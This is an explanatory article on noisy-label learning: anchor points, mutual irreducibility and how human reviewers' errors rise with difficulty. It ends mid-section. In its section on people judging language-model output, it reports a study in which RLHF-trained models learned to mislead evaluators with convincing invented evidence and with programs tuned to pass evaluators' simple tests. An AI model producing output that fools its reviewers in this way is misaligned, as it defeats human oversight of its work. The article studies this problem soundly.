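# Anchor points, irreducibility and human errors that grow with difficulty

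## What must hold before true labels can be recovered from noisy ones?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and some of those labels are wrong. Experts cost too much to label a large dataset by hand. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that researchers therefore often turn to crowds of non-experts, or to search engines, using the search keyword as the label. Learning from such data is called learning with noisy labels. In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) trace its study back to work by Angluin and Laird from 1988, in which every label flips with the same fixed probability.

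The same problem arises when a model trains on people's grades of an AI system's output. A grader who misses a subtle mistake supplies a wrong label, and no one can tell from the label alone that it is wrong.

Under some conditions, statistical methods can correct for labelling errors and even estimate how often labellers err without any true labels. Some of these conditions restrict how mistakes arise, while others restrict what the classes themselves look like, however they are labelled.

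### The setting

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems and marks each one "correct" or "flawed". Half of the solutions are actually correct and half are flawed. Each half contains 400 that are easy to check and 100 that are hard. The example is invented, so the figures computed from it do not come from any study.

The reviewer is the *supervisor*, the person or model whose judgments serve as training labels. Each solution has a *clean label*, its true class, and a *noisy label*, the class the reviewer gave it. Any label from a fallible source is called noisy, even when it is correct. The example also assumes a *determinate truth*, meaning that each solution has one correct verdict, even if the reviewer cannot find it.

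For each solution x, the *clean posterior*, c(x), is the probability that x is truly correct, given its content. If the content of x determines whether it is correct, c(x) is 0 or 1. The *noisy posterior*, n(x), is the probability that the reviewer marks x "correct". The data reflect only the noisy posterior. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) treat n(x) as known in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. They acknowledge that this may seem odd when each input has only one label, but reply that regression tools can estimate n(x), and in practice a model does so by learning from many inputs at once.

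The link between the two posteriors is the *transition matrix*, a table T(x) whose entry Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that an input x of true class i receives the label j. With two classes, two error rates fill the whole table. Write ρ₊(x) for the chance that the reviewer marks a correct solution "flawed", and ρ₋(x) for the chance that a flawed solution passes as "correct". A solution can earn the label "correct" in two ways, by being correct and escaping an error or by being flawed and profiting from one, so

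n(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) · c(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − c(x)).

The same reasoning extends to more classes, where the probability of noisy label j is the sum, over all true classes i, of Tᵢⱼ(x) times the clean posterior of class i.

The error rates in this identity can vary from input to input in any way. Here, *difficulty-correlated error* means that a supervisor's error rate rises with how hard the input is for that supervisor. *Systematic error* means that the supervisor's most probable label for a given input is wrong. With two classes, this means the error rate on that input is above one half.

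### Why one label per input is not enough

The data give the left side of the identity, the noisy posterior, but the right side has three unknowns: the clean posterior and the supervisor's two error rates. Liu, Cheng and Zhang give an example with a noisy posterior of 0.7. The input could belong to the positive class with certainty, with a supervisor who errs 30% of the time. Or the clean posterior could be 0.7, with a more careful supervisor who mislabels 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7. We could not tell which explanation is correct from any number of labels by this supervisor on this kind of input.

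Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. The matrix T(x) is not identifiable. A third explanation of the 0.7 is that the input is certainly negative and the supervisor gets it wrong 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues' definition disregards this explanation because it amounts to swapping the names of the two classes, but it still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the supervisor can be trusted.

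One approach is to collect additional data. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per input are enough to identify the noise matrix when the labels are informative. One can also use *trusted labels*, which come from a procedure believed to be correct even on hard inputs. Patrini and colleagues mention cleaning part of the training data by hand, which gives the matrix directly. Both kinds of data cost money, and most of the literature makes assumptions instead.

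### Class-level noise

The first assumption is that one transition matrix holds for every input. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with Ỹ for the noisy label and Y for the clean one,

p(Ỹ | Y, X) = p(Ỹ | Y).

Under *class-level noise*, the chance of each label depends only on the true class, not on anything else about the input. This implies that the reviewer is equally likely to accept two flawed solutions, even if one has a dropped minus sign in its second line and the other has a gap in a nine-page argument.

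Few people believe this literally. Patrini and colleagues call it an approximation of real-world corruption and defend it for cases such as dog breeds, where the classes may be so alike that a non-expert confuses them whatever the particular animal. Its attraction is mathematical. The error rates lose their dependence on x, and the identity shrinks to the form that Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, use:

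n(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · c(x) + ρ₋.

They also require ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be less than one. The noisy posterior is then a straight-line function of the clean posterior with a positive slope, so both rank the inputs in the same order. The noisy posterior always lies between ρ₋ and 1 − ρ₊.

If somebody knows the two error rates, the rest is easy. Solving for the clean posterior gives

c(x) = (n(x) − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

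Patrini and colleagues build the same correction into neural network training. A network learns by reducing a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The "backward" correction multiplies the loss by the inverse of the matrix, so that the average loss on noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. The "forward" correction passes the network's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels.

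Forward correction can improve accuracy greatly. One test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, relabelled 60% of the 2s as 7s, 60% of the 7s as 1s, and did the same with a few other pairs. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 53.0%, while forward correction with the true matrix reached 97.3%. The wrong label was the most probable one for the affected digits, but the network still learned the right answers because the correction used the exact error rates and those rates were the same for every image of a digit.

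Class-level noise is not enough to recover the true labels if the error rates are unknown. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 solutions errs on 13.6% of them, equally often on correct and flawed, easy and hard. On average, 68 correct solutions are labeled "flawed" and 68 flawed ones "correct". The noisy posterior is 0.864 for every correct solution and 0.136 for every flawed one. For an observer who sees only these two values, any error rate from 0 to 13.6%, equal in both directions, is consistent with them. If the rate is 0, the reviewer never errs and the solutions themselves are uncertain, with clean posteriors of 0.864 and 0.136. If it is 5%, the clean posteriors are about 0.904 and 0.096.

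Determinate truth would rule out all of these explanations except the last, because every clean posterior would have to be 0 or 1. But that is a strong assumption to make about every input, and existing methods rely on weaker ones.

### Anchor points

An *anchor point* for a class is an input that belongs to it with probability one. That is the definition in Zhang and colleagues; *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) widens it to inputs whose probability is close to one. At an exact anchor point for class i, every term of the sum except one vanishes, and what remains is

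P(label j | x) = Tᵢⱼ.

The noisy posterior at that input is therefore row i of the matrix. One anchor point per class gives the whole matrix, and if the noise depends only on the true class, the same matrix applies to every other input, however uncertain its class.

Opinions differ on how easily real data meet this condition. Liu and Tao think it is mild, because an input far from the boundary between the classes probably has a clean posterior for the other class of zero or nearly zero. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* describes the condition as quite strong for some applications. It also shows that when the condition fails and a method treats other inputs as anchor points, the method estimates the true matrix multiplied by the clean posteriors of those inputs.

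A small error in the matrix can change which class is most probable. In a five-class illustration from the same work, the true matrix gives the fourth class the highest clean posterior, 0.30. Changing two entries, by an amount that adds up to 2% of the matrix, lowers the fourth class to 0.26 and makes the third the most probable at 0.28.

### Mutual irreducibility

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, instead examine what the set of inputs under each label consists of. Their application is a radiation detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Nobody can collect a pure sample of either, since fission emits both and background radiation adds more.

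Let P₁ be the distribution of truly correct solutions and P₀ that of truly flawed ones. The *contamination model* describes the two piles as fixed mixtures:

pile marked "flawed" = (1 − π₀) · P₀ + π₀ · P₁

pile marked "correct" = (1 − π₁) · P₁ + π₁ · P₀

The proportions π differ from the error rates ρ. An error rate is the share of a true class that gets the wrong label, while π₀ is the share of solutions labelled "flawed" that are correct. In the running example both equal 13.6% because the classes are the same size. If there were 900 correct and 100 flawed solutions, the same reviewer would label about 122 correct solutions and 86 flawed ones "flawed", and π₀ would be 59%.

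The model also assumes class-level noise. In the model, P₁ itself contaminates the "flawed" pile, so the correct solutions that end up there must be a fair sample of all correct solutions. Evenly spread errors meet this condition. Of the 68 correct solutions in the pile, about 54 are easy and 14 are hard, the same four-to-one ratio as among all correct solutions.

Blanchard and colleagues then ask when the piles determine their ingredients, and arrive at two requirements. The total noise π₀ + π₁ must be less than one, which they gloss as a majority of the labels being correct on average. Without this limit, anyone could exchange the two classes and obtain a second solution. The other requirement is *mutual irreducibility*. Neither class may be a mixture that contains some of the other; there must be no way to write

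P₀ = γ · P₁ + (1 − γ) · F, with γ above zero and F any distribution,

and none with P₀ and P₁ exchanged. To see the reason, suppose that a tenth of the flawed solutions were distributed exactly like correct ones. The pile marked "flawed" would then contain a portion that looks like P₁, and an observer could put it down to the reviewer's mistakes or to the nature of flawed solutions. The piles would be identical either way. Mutual irreducibility settles the question by decree, attributing as much as possible to the mistakes, which is why Blanchard and colleagues speak of maximal denoising.

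Anchor points for both classes guarantee mutual irreducibility. A set S of solutions is an anchor set for the correct class if it occurs among correct solutions but never among flawed ones, so that P₁(S) > 0 and P₀(S) = 0. If P₀ contained a share γ > 0 of P₁, then P₀(S) would be at least γ · P₁(S), which is above zero. This contradicts P₀(S) = 0, so P₀ contains no share of P₁. By the same argument, an anchor set for the flawed class ensures that P₁ contains no share of P₀.

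Mutual irreducibility does not guarantee anchor points, and Liu and colleagues accordingly call the anchor condition the stronger one. Two bell curves of equal width and different centres overlap everywhere, so no point belongs to one class with certainty. But far out on either side, one curve becomes negligible next to the other, which is enough for mutual irreducibility. Blanchard and colleagues prove that two classes are mutually irreducible exactly when the clean posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 across the inputs. Exact anchor points are inputs where the posterior equals 0 or 1, which mutual irreducibility does not require. The two conditions differ little under the wider definition of anchor points, which admits inputs with a probability close to one.

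Anchor points and irreducibility are both conditions on the clean data, so they don't depend on how careful the reviewer is. The assumptions about the reviewer are class-level noise and the limit on total noise. In the running example, every solution is an anchor point for its class because it has a definite true label, whoever reviews it.

### Reading error rates off the extremes

The conditions together turn into a recipe. Liu and Tao prove it for two classes:

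1. Train a model on the noisy labels until it predicts, for each input, how probable the label "correct" is. This yields an estimate of n(x).
2. Find the input with the lowest value. Since n(x) never falls below ρ₋ and equals ρ₋ wherever the clean posterior is 0, an anchor point for the flawed class makes the minimum equal to ρ₋.
3. Find the input with the highest value. By the same reasoning the maximum is 1 − ρ₊.
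4. Put both rates into the formula for c(x), and compute the clean posterior of every input.

For the 1,000 solutions the lowest value is 0.136, which the method takes as the rate at which flawed solutions pass. The highest is 0.864, so the rate at which correct solutions fail is 1 − 0.864 = 0.136. Step 4 gives (0.864 − 0.136) / 0.728 = 1 for the correct solutions and 0 for the flawed ones. The method has recovered the error rate and all 1,000 verdicts without using any true labels. It also works without information about which solutions are hard, because errors fall on easy and hard solutions in proportion to their numbers (about 109 and 27 of the 136), and a hard solution has the same noisy posterior as an easy one of its class. Blanchard and colleagues derive their contamination proportions from the same two extremes and the size of each pile, and for this example the result is again 13.6%.

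Patrini and colleagues extend the method to many classes. For each label, they pick the input with the highest noisy posterior and copy its whole row of probabilities into the matrix. Their guarantee requires anchor points, which they call "perfect examples", and a network that models the noisy posterior accurately. They find the second requirement harder to justify.

In practice, the estimated error rate can be too high or too low. If the clearest solutions had clean posteriors of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, the extremes of the noisy posterior would be 0.828 and 0.172, and the estimated error rate would be 17.2%, more than a quarter above the true rate. Overconfident networks can make the estimate too low. Zhang and colleagues show that a network trained on noisy labels tends to predict probabilities more extreme than any the true matrix allows, and with two classes such values lead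 to an underestimate of the supervisor's error rate. To reduce the effect of outliers, Patrini and colleagues mostly use the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, and Blanchard and colleagues use the 1st and 99th percentiles.

Even with that precaution, the estimate was not always accurate. Blanchard and colleagues mixed known amounts of contamination into images of the digits 3 and 8. When the two proportions added up to 0.35, the extremes gave a total of 0.16, and when they added up to 0.20, the extremes gave 0.07. The same method did much better in one setting on synthetic waveforms, where it gave 0.33 against a true 0.35. For the first digits test, a different estimator, based on the trade-off curve between the two kinds of classification error, gave 0.39. Blanchard and colleagues add that other groups report better results with the extremes, and they leave the discrepancy unexplained.

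Another weakness, noted in *Dual T* (2020), is that the rule of finding anchor points by the highest noisy posterior has been proved only for two classes. On MNIST, forward correction scored 97.3% with the true matrix and 64.9% with the estimated one. The design of the test explains at least part of the loss. Since 60% of the 2s carry the label 7 and only 40% of the 7s do, the image most likely to carry the label 7 is a 2, and the estimator uses the row for 2 as the row for 7. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of each class into a neighbouring one, which can cause the same error in every row. Correction with the estimated matrix reached 15.9%, slightly below the 17.1% of ordinary training, while the true matrix gave 68.4%. This failure can't occur with two classes whose error rates add up to less than one, because under class-level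 noise the noisy posterior then always rises with the clean one.

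## How do human errors change with difficulty?

So far, the reviewer of the 1,000 solutions has misjudged the same share of easy and hard ones, 13.6%. Real reviewers' error rates are rarely so uniform. A dropped minus sign in a three-line calculation is easier to catch than a gap on the sixth page of a proof, so most people will misjudge more of the proofs. How steeply the error rate rises with difficulty, and whether it stays below one half, matter a lot for methods that estimate the rate from the labels.

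### Two meanings of "hard"

An input can be hard because its answer is uncertain, or because it has a definite answer that the reviewer can't find. If a problem is worded so vaguely that competent mathematicians would split evenly over whether a solution answers it, the clean posterior is near one half, however careful the reviewer is. A nine-page argument, by contrast, either has a gap or it doesn't, so its clean posterior is 0 or 1 and the difficulty lies entirely in the reviewer's error rate. We can't tell from the labels alone which kind of difficulty we are looking at, just as we couldn't tell from them what produced the noisy posterior of 0.7.

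Label-noise theory usually treats hard inputs as those whose correct answer is uncertain. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe a family of noise models in which error rates are highest where the clean posterior is near one half and lowest where it is near 0 or 1. They give a simple example and call it reasonable for human annotation, because one expects more noise on inputs that are intrinsically hard. In that example every input has a definite class, and errors are more frequent closer to the boundary between the classes. This is nearer to the reviewer's situation, but it still equates hard inputs with borderline ones. A reviewer can miss a fatal gap in a proof even when the proof is not borderline and is plainly invalid to anyone who sees the gap.

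In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) write that when people label features of language, current theory cannot determine the correct label for the hard cases. They contrast this with medical conditions, where a true label presumably exists even for the patients who are hardest to diagnose. They advise researchers to leave hard cases out of test data. This makes sense if those cases have no correct label to test against, but in diagnosis it would exclude cases that do have one.

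Supervising a capable AI system is often like diagnosis, in that there is a right answer the supervisor may miss. Tone or tact may have no definite answer, but a program works or fails whether or not the person checking it can tell. Dutch word puzzles are a small example. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single cause. The model seemed better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing among them. Checking someone else's solution is a different task from solving a puzzle, though, and is often easier.

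### Three ways for errors to grow

Errors can grow with difficulty in several ways, and later arguments depend on which one applies. The table gives error rates for four imaginary reviewers of the 1,000 solutions. Each makes 136 errors in total, so their overall accuracy is the same.

| Reviewer | Easy, correct (400) | Easy, flawed (400) | Hard, correct (100) | Hard, flawed (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
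| Errors spread evenly | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Errors that rise towards guessing | 7% | 7% | 40% | 40% |
| Systematic errors | 2% | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Systematic errors in one direction | 2% | 9% | 2% | 90% |

*Errors that rise towards guessing* come from a reviewer who gradually becomes less able to follow solutions as they get harder. On the hardest solutions the reviewer does little better than chance, but at every level of difficulty the reviewer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

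Ignorance alone can't explain *systematic errors* in both directions, where reviewers reject correct work and accept flawed work. Something has to lead them to the wrong verdict. For example, a correct proof may take an unfamiliar shortcut that looks like a mistake, while a flawed one follows a familiar pattern.

*Systematic errors in one direction* can occur without such misleading evidence. Suppose a reviewer passes every solution in which they find no mistake. They will rarely reject a correct solution, and they will catch most of the easy flawed ones, but they will pass the hard flawed ones because they can't see the flaws. The reviewer can therefore be nearly perfect on 900 solutions and wrong on 90 of the remaining 100.

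Menon and colleagues make the common assumption that the two error rates at any single input add up to less than 100%. This excludes the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, whose rates on hard solutions add up to 120%, but not the reviewer who passes whatever looks sound, whose rates of 2% and 90% add up to 92%. The assumption keeps every error rate below 50% only if the two rates at each input are also equal, a special case that Menon and colleagues treat separately.

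### Evidence from annotators

The best evidence that human error rates rise towards the level of guessing as items get harder comes from studies in which many people label the same items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman start from a deliberately crude model in which annotators all agree on easy items and each toss a coin on hard ones. Some hard items then look easy because the tosses happen to match. If two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 100, there are probably about 100 more hard items among the 900 they agree on, since two fair coins match half the time. At 95% confidence, there could be as many as 125 of these.

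Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, argue that differences between annotators come from personal biases as well as lapses of attention. Each person may favour a particular category, and this bias matters most on items that are hard to decide. They cite earlier work by Reidsma and op den Akker, who found that one annotator's biases can be regular enough for a classifier to learn.

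In a follow-up, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, tested the coin-toss model on real labels. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, for instance whether a sentence about the Beatles' fees for sessions at the Cavern Club implies that they performed there. The researchers collected 20 labels for each of 800 sentence pairs, from 441 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They then asked how many types of item it takes to explain the pattern of answers. Two types, "follows" and "does not follow", fitted badly. Three types fitted well:

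- 298 pairs on which people answered "follows" about 89% of the time
- 343 pairs on which they did so about 20% of the time
- 159 pairs on which they did so about 55% of the time, which is close to a fair coin

They fitted the model to half of the labels, and it also fitted the other half well. A model with two types of item and annotators of varying quality fitted poorly, so differences between annotators alone could not explain the pattern. The true share of hard items in such material may be higher than one in five, since the dataset already excluded about 400 pairs that experts disagreed on or one of the organisers objected to.

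Guessing on the hard pairs is enough to explain how often people disagreed with the experts. The majority of ten labels differed from the expert verdict on 7.5% of pairs in one half of the data and 9.2% in the other, or about 60 and 74 pairs. If people guessed on 159 pairs, the majority would be wrong on roughly half of them, about 80. But people could also have been systematically wrong about some pairs. The model sorts pairs by how people answer, so a pair that 80% of people misjudge would end up among the clear cases.

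The division into easy and hard is a simplification. In *Difficult Cases* (2014), by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 20 students marked whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier one. The task is subjective, so "hard" probably means that the answer is uncertain. The students were unanimous on 24% of the words, and their votes on the rest covered every possible split. On the words classed as hard, between 66% and 71% of labels still matched the majority. A classifier trained only on easy words got 78.1% of other easy words right, but adding the hard words to its training data lowered this to 76.4%. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov call such damage "hard case bias". The loss is small, but it means that labels on hard inputs can make a classifier worse even when they are better than guesses.

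### When disagreement stands in for difficulty

All of these studies identify hard items by the disagreement they cause, as does *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating machine translation. It counts an item as easy if all three annotators agree and as hard if only two do. When language models judged translations from English into Chinese, their agreement with the annotators was 14.2% lower on hard items than on easy ones for faithfulness, 11.6% lower for fluency and 6.5% lower for consistency of style. Part of that drop may come from the human labels, because a two-to-one vote is a less reliable reference than a unanimous one.

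Disagreement is a fair measure of difficulty as long as people guess when they are lost, but it fails when they make the same errors. If three independent reviewers behave as in the last row of the table, all three will pass a given hard flawed solution with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, and a rule based on agreement would then label the solution easy. Three reviewers who err 40% of the time would agree on a hard solution only 28% of the time. So the more one-sided the errors are, the harder they are to detect in a study of this kind. To find errors that reviewers share, researchers need another source of correct answers.

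### People judging the output of language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had such answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training language models. A reward model learns to imitate human evaluations, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this training improves the output or only makes people more likely to approve of it.

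In one task, 35 freelancers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it and write their own tests. A much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether the program was correct. In both tasks, evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on the same 250 questions.

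| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate after RLHF, and the evaluators didn't spend less time checking their answers. On the reading questions they used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after it, 558 seconds against 540. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, so a few easily fooled evaluators can't account for the result.

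Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was convincing. Programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, and training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. One program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before RLHF.

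The questions were the same, so they had not become harder. For a supervisor, difficulty depends on both the question and the answer, and training can raise it. Rewarding a model for approval tends to favor flawed answers that reviewers pass, and it does not comparably favor correct answers that look wrong. This should push reviewers' errors toward accepting wrong answers, which fits the rising approval of wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

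The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length. Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary the evaluators' skill. The experiment also compared outputs from before and after training, not easy and hard questions, so it doesn't show how error rates rise with difficulty in general.

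### Errors in answer keys

Even experts working without a time limit make many mistakes on hard material. Benchmarks for AI models can be used to check this, because people write and vet the problems and the scoring rules. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the new version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

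FrontierMath sorts its problems by difficulty, and Epoch AI's review did not find a higher error rate in the hardest group. In Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, Epoch AI corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7. If each correction or removal counts as one faulty problem, the error rate was 43% in the lower tiers and 38% in Tier 4. With only 50 problems in Tier 4, however, the underlying rate there could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Errors in research-level problems may also be harder to find, so reviewers may have missed more of them. The comparison also covers only the upper end of the difficulty scale, since nearly all of these problems would be hard for an ordinary reviewer.

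An audit of programming tasks produced an even higher figure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in open-source software, and automatic tests check the fix. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features outside the description, and another 5.1% had other problems.

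OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, so without a comparison to easy tasks, the figure cannot show that flaws become more common as tasks get harder. Flaws may even cause the apparent difficulty, because a task whose tests reject correct solutions will look hard however simple the underlying fault is. If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

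These flaws mostly make correct work fail, rather than letting through work that only looks sound, but the opposite error also occurs. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes one person's audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends instead. The most common fault was leniency, and many tests barely checked the required function. One auditor's judgment is weaker evidence than that of six engineers per task, although the random sample avoids the problem of looking only at failures. The direction of error evidently depends on how the checking works, since a test that demands one particular solution rejects other correct ones, while a test that checks too little accepts bad work.

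### How often does error pass one half?

None of these studies measures how often a supervisor's error rate on a hard input exceeds one half. Still, the averages from Wen and colleagues allow a rough lower bound. After training with the general reward model, evaluators approved 70.2% of wrong answers to the reading questions. Let q be the share of wrong answers that a randomly chosen evaluator would more probably approve than reject. The approval rate is at most 100% on those answers and at most 50% on the others, so

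0.702 ≤ q + 0.5 · (1 − q), which gives q ≥ 0.404.

This pool of evaluators would then have made systematic errors on at least 40% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives at least 30% for the reward model built for the task. Both figures are rough, since chance affects any result from at most 250 questions. The lower bound for the programs is zero, because an average of 47.9% could mean either that evaluators were near guessing on every wrong program or that about half of the wrong programs fooled every evaluator.

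So people do make systematic errors when they judge model output under time pressure, and a sizeable share of wrong answers can cause such errors. The evidence here doesn't settle how the frequency of these errors changes with difficulty. A study that did would need many judgments of the same output, to estimate an error rate for that output instead of an average over hundreds. It would also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the judgments, such as how long an expert takes to find the answer. Finally, it would need trusted labels, which are scarcest for the inputs that reviewers struggle with most. For example, two in five FrontierMath problems turned out to need correction or removal, even though expert mathematicians had vetted them.

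## Can one error rate per class describe such errors?

Difficulty-correlated errors directly contradict only the class-level noise condition, since anchor points and mutual irreducibility don't depend on the reviewer. If the reviewer misses a larger share of hard flaws than easy ones, no single error rate describes the flawed solutions, so the condition is false.

### What the average hides

The reviewer with systematic errors in both directions misjudges 2% of the 800 easy solutions and 60% of the 200 hard ones, which makes 16 and 120 mistakes, or 136 in total. Both classes contain the same mix of easy and hard solutions, so the averaged transition matrix has an error rate of 13.6% for each class, the same as for the reviewer whose errors are spread evenly. Counting the mistakes in a large random sample with trusted labels would give this matrix.

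The averaged rate is almost seven times the true rate for the easy solutions and less than a quarter of it for the hard ones. The last column of the table shows the result of using this average in the formula for the clean posterior.

| Solutions | Error rate | Chance of the label "correct" | Estimated chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct (400) | 2% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Easy, flawed (400) | 2% | 0.02 | −0.16 |
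| Hard, correct (100) | 60% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Hard, flawed (100) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Probabilities can't be 1.16 or −0.16, so a program would round these values to 1 and 0. All 800 easy verdicts then come out right, but all 200 hard ones come out wrong. The correction makes the hard verdicts slightly worse, moving a correct hard solution from 0.40 to 0.36. With the hard group's own error rate, the same formula would have given the right answer: (0.40 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60 − 0.60) = 1.

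Any single rate between 2% and 60% misses the two true rates by 58 percentage points in total, so changing the rate within that range only shifts error from one group to the other. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that using one matrix for two groups causes a total error that grows in proportion to the distance between the groups' own matrices.

### When difficulty coincides with class

However, one matrix describes the reviewer exactly if all solutions of the same class are equally difficult. Suppose every correct solution is equally easy to recognise, and the reviewer rejects only 2% of them, while every flawed solution contains an equally well-hidden mistake, and the reviewer passes 60% of them. Errors still rise with difficulty, but difficulty differs only between the two classes.

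Estimating the error rates from the extremes then works. The noisy posterior is 0.98 for correct solutions and 0.60 for flawed ones, which gives error rates of 2% and 60%. The clean posterior is therefore (0.98 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 1 for correct solutions and (0.60 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0 for flawed ones. We can recover the true verdict on every solution, even though this reviewer makes 310 mistakes, more than twice as many as the reviewer with 136.

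Class can determine the error rate when the checking procedure differs between classes. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, mention medical case-control studies, where patients and healthy controls may undergo different tests. When a reviewer checks solutions, one rate per class easily fails because some flaws are better hidden than others. The reviewer who passes 9% of the easy flawed solutions and 90% of the hard ones comes close to having one rate per class, since difficulty matters only among flawed solutions, but that class still needs two error rates.

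### Why noisy labels alone cannot refute the assumption

The concentrated errors produce four noisy posteriors: 0.98, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.02. As with evenly spread errors, an observer could mistake these for the clean posteriors and conclude that the reviewer never errs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as one of the wrong solutions that training can reach. The model learns to predict the noisy labels and pairs its predictions with the identity matrix, which represents a reviewer who makes no errors.

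Zhang and colleagues assume class-level noise throughout, but an error rate of zero on every input fits any noisy posterior, whatever produced it. Because a zero error rate is a case of class-level noise, no number of noisy labels can prove class-level noise false.

If truth is determinate, so that every clean posterior is 0 or 1, then under class-level noise the noisy posterior can take only two values: ρ₋ for flawed solutions and 1 − ρ₊ for correct ones. Finding four values would refute the assumption of one error rate per class, even without knowing which solutions are correct. But it is difficult to measure the noisy posterior of individual solutions accurately, because this takes either many labels for each solution or a very good model.

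The sentence pairs that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman studied come close to such a test, because each pair had 20 labels. Fitting those labels took three types of pair. If every pair has a right answer, one error rate per class can't explain this, because it would produce only two types. But the pairs in the middle, on which people split almost evenly, may have no right answer. The experts' agreement on these pairs is evidence against that possibility but doesn't rule it out.

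Despite its name, Poyiadzi and colleagues' own test checks whether the two classes have the same error rate. It assumes, rather than tests, that the rate is constant within each class. Experts must supply inputs whose clean posterior is one half. If the error rates are equal, the noisy posterior at those inputs is also one half; otherwise it is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2. A later version, *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023), still needs such inputs. None of the 1,000 solutions would qualify, since each is definitely correct or definitely flawed.

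### A test on human labels

With true labels available, the test becomes much easier. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had people relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image, and 747 workers took part in all. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has three sets of labels, each wrong on 17% to 18% of images. CIFAR-100N was made from CIFAR-100 in the same way, but with one worker per image, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. The researchers treated the original CIFAR labels, which students had checked by hand, as the truth.

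Three labels are too few to estimate an error rate for a single image, so Wei and colleagues pooled similar images:

1. They trained a network on the true labels and used its internal features to divide the images of each true class into five clusters.
2. In each cluster, they counted how often workers gave each label. Under class-level noise, all five clusters of deer, for example, should show the same frequencies apart from chance.
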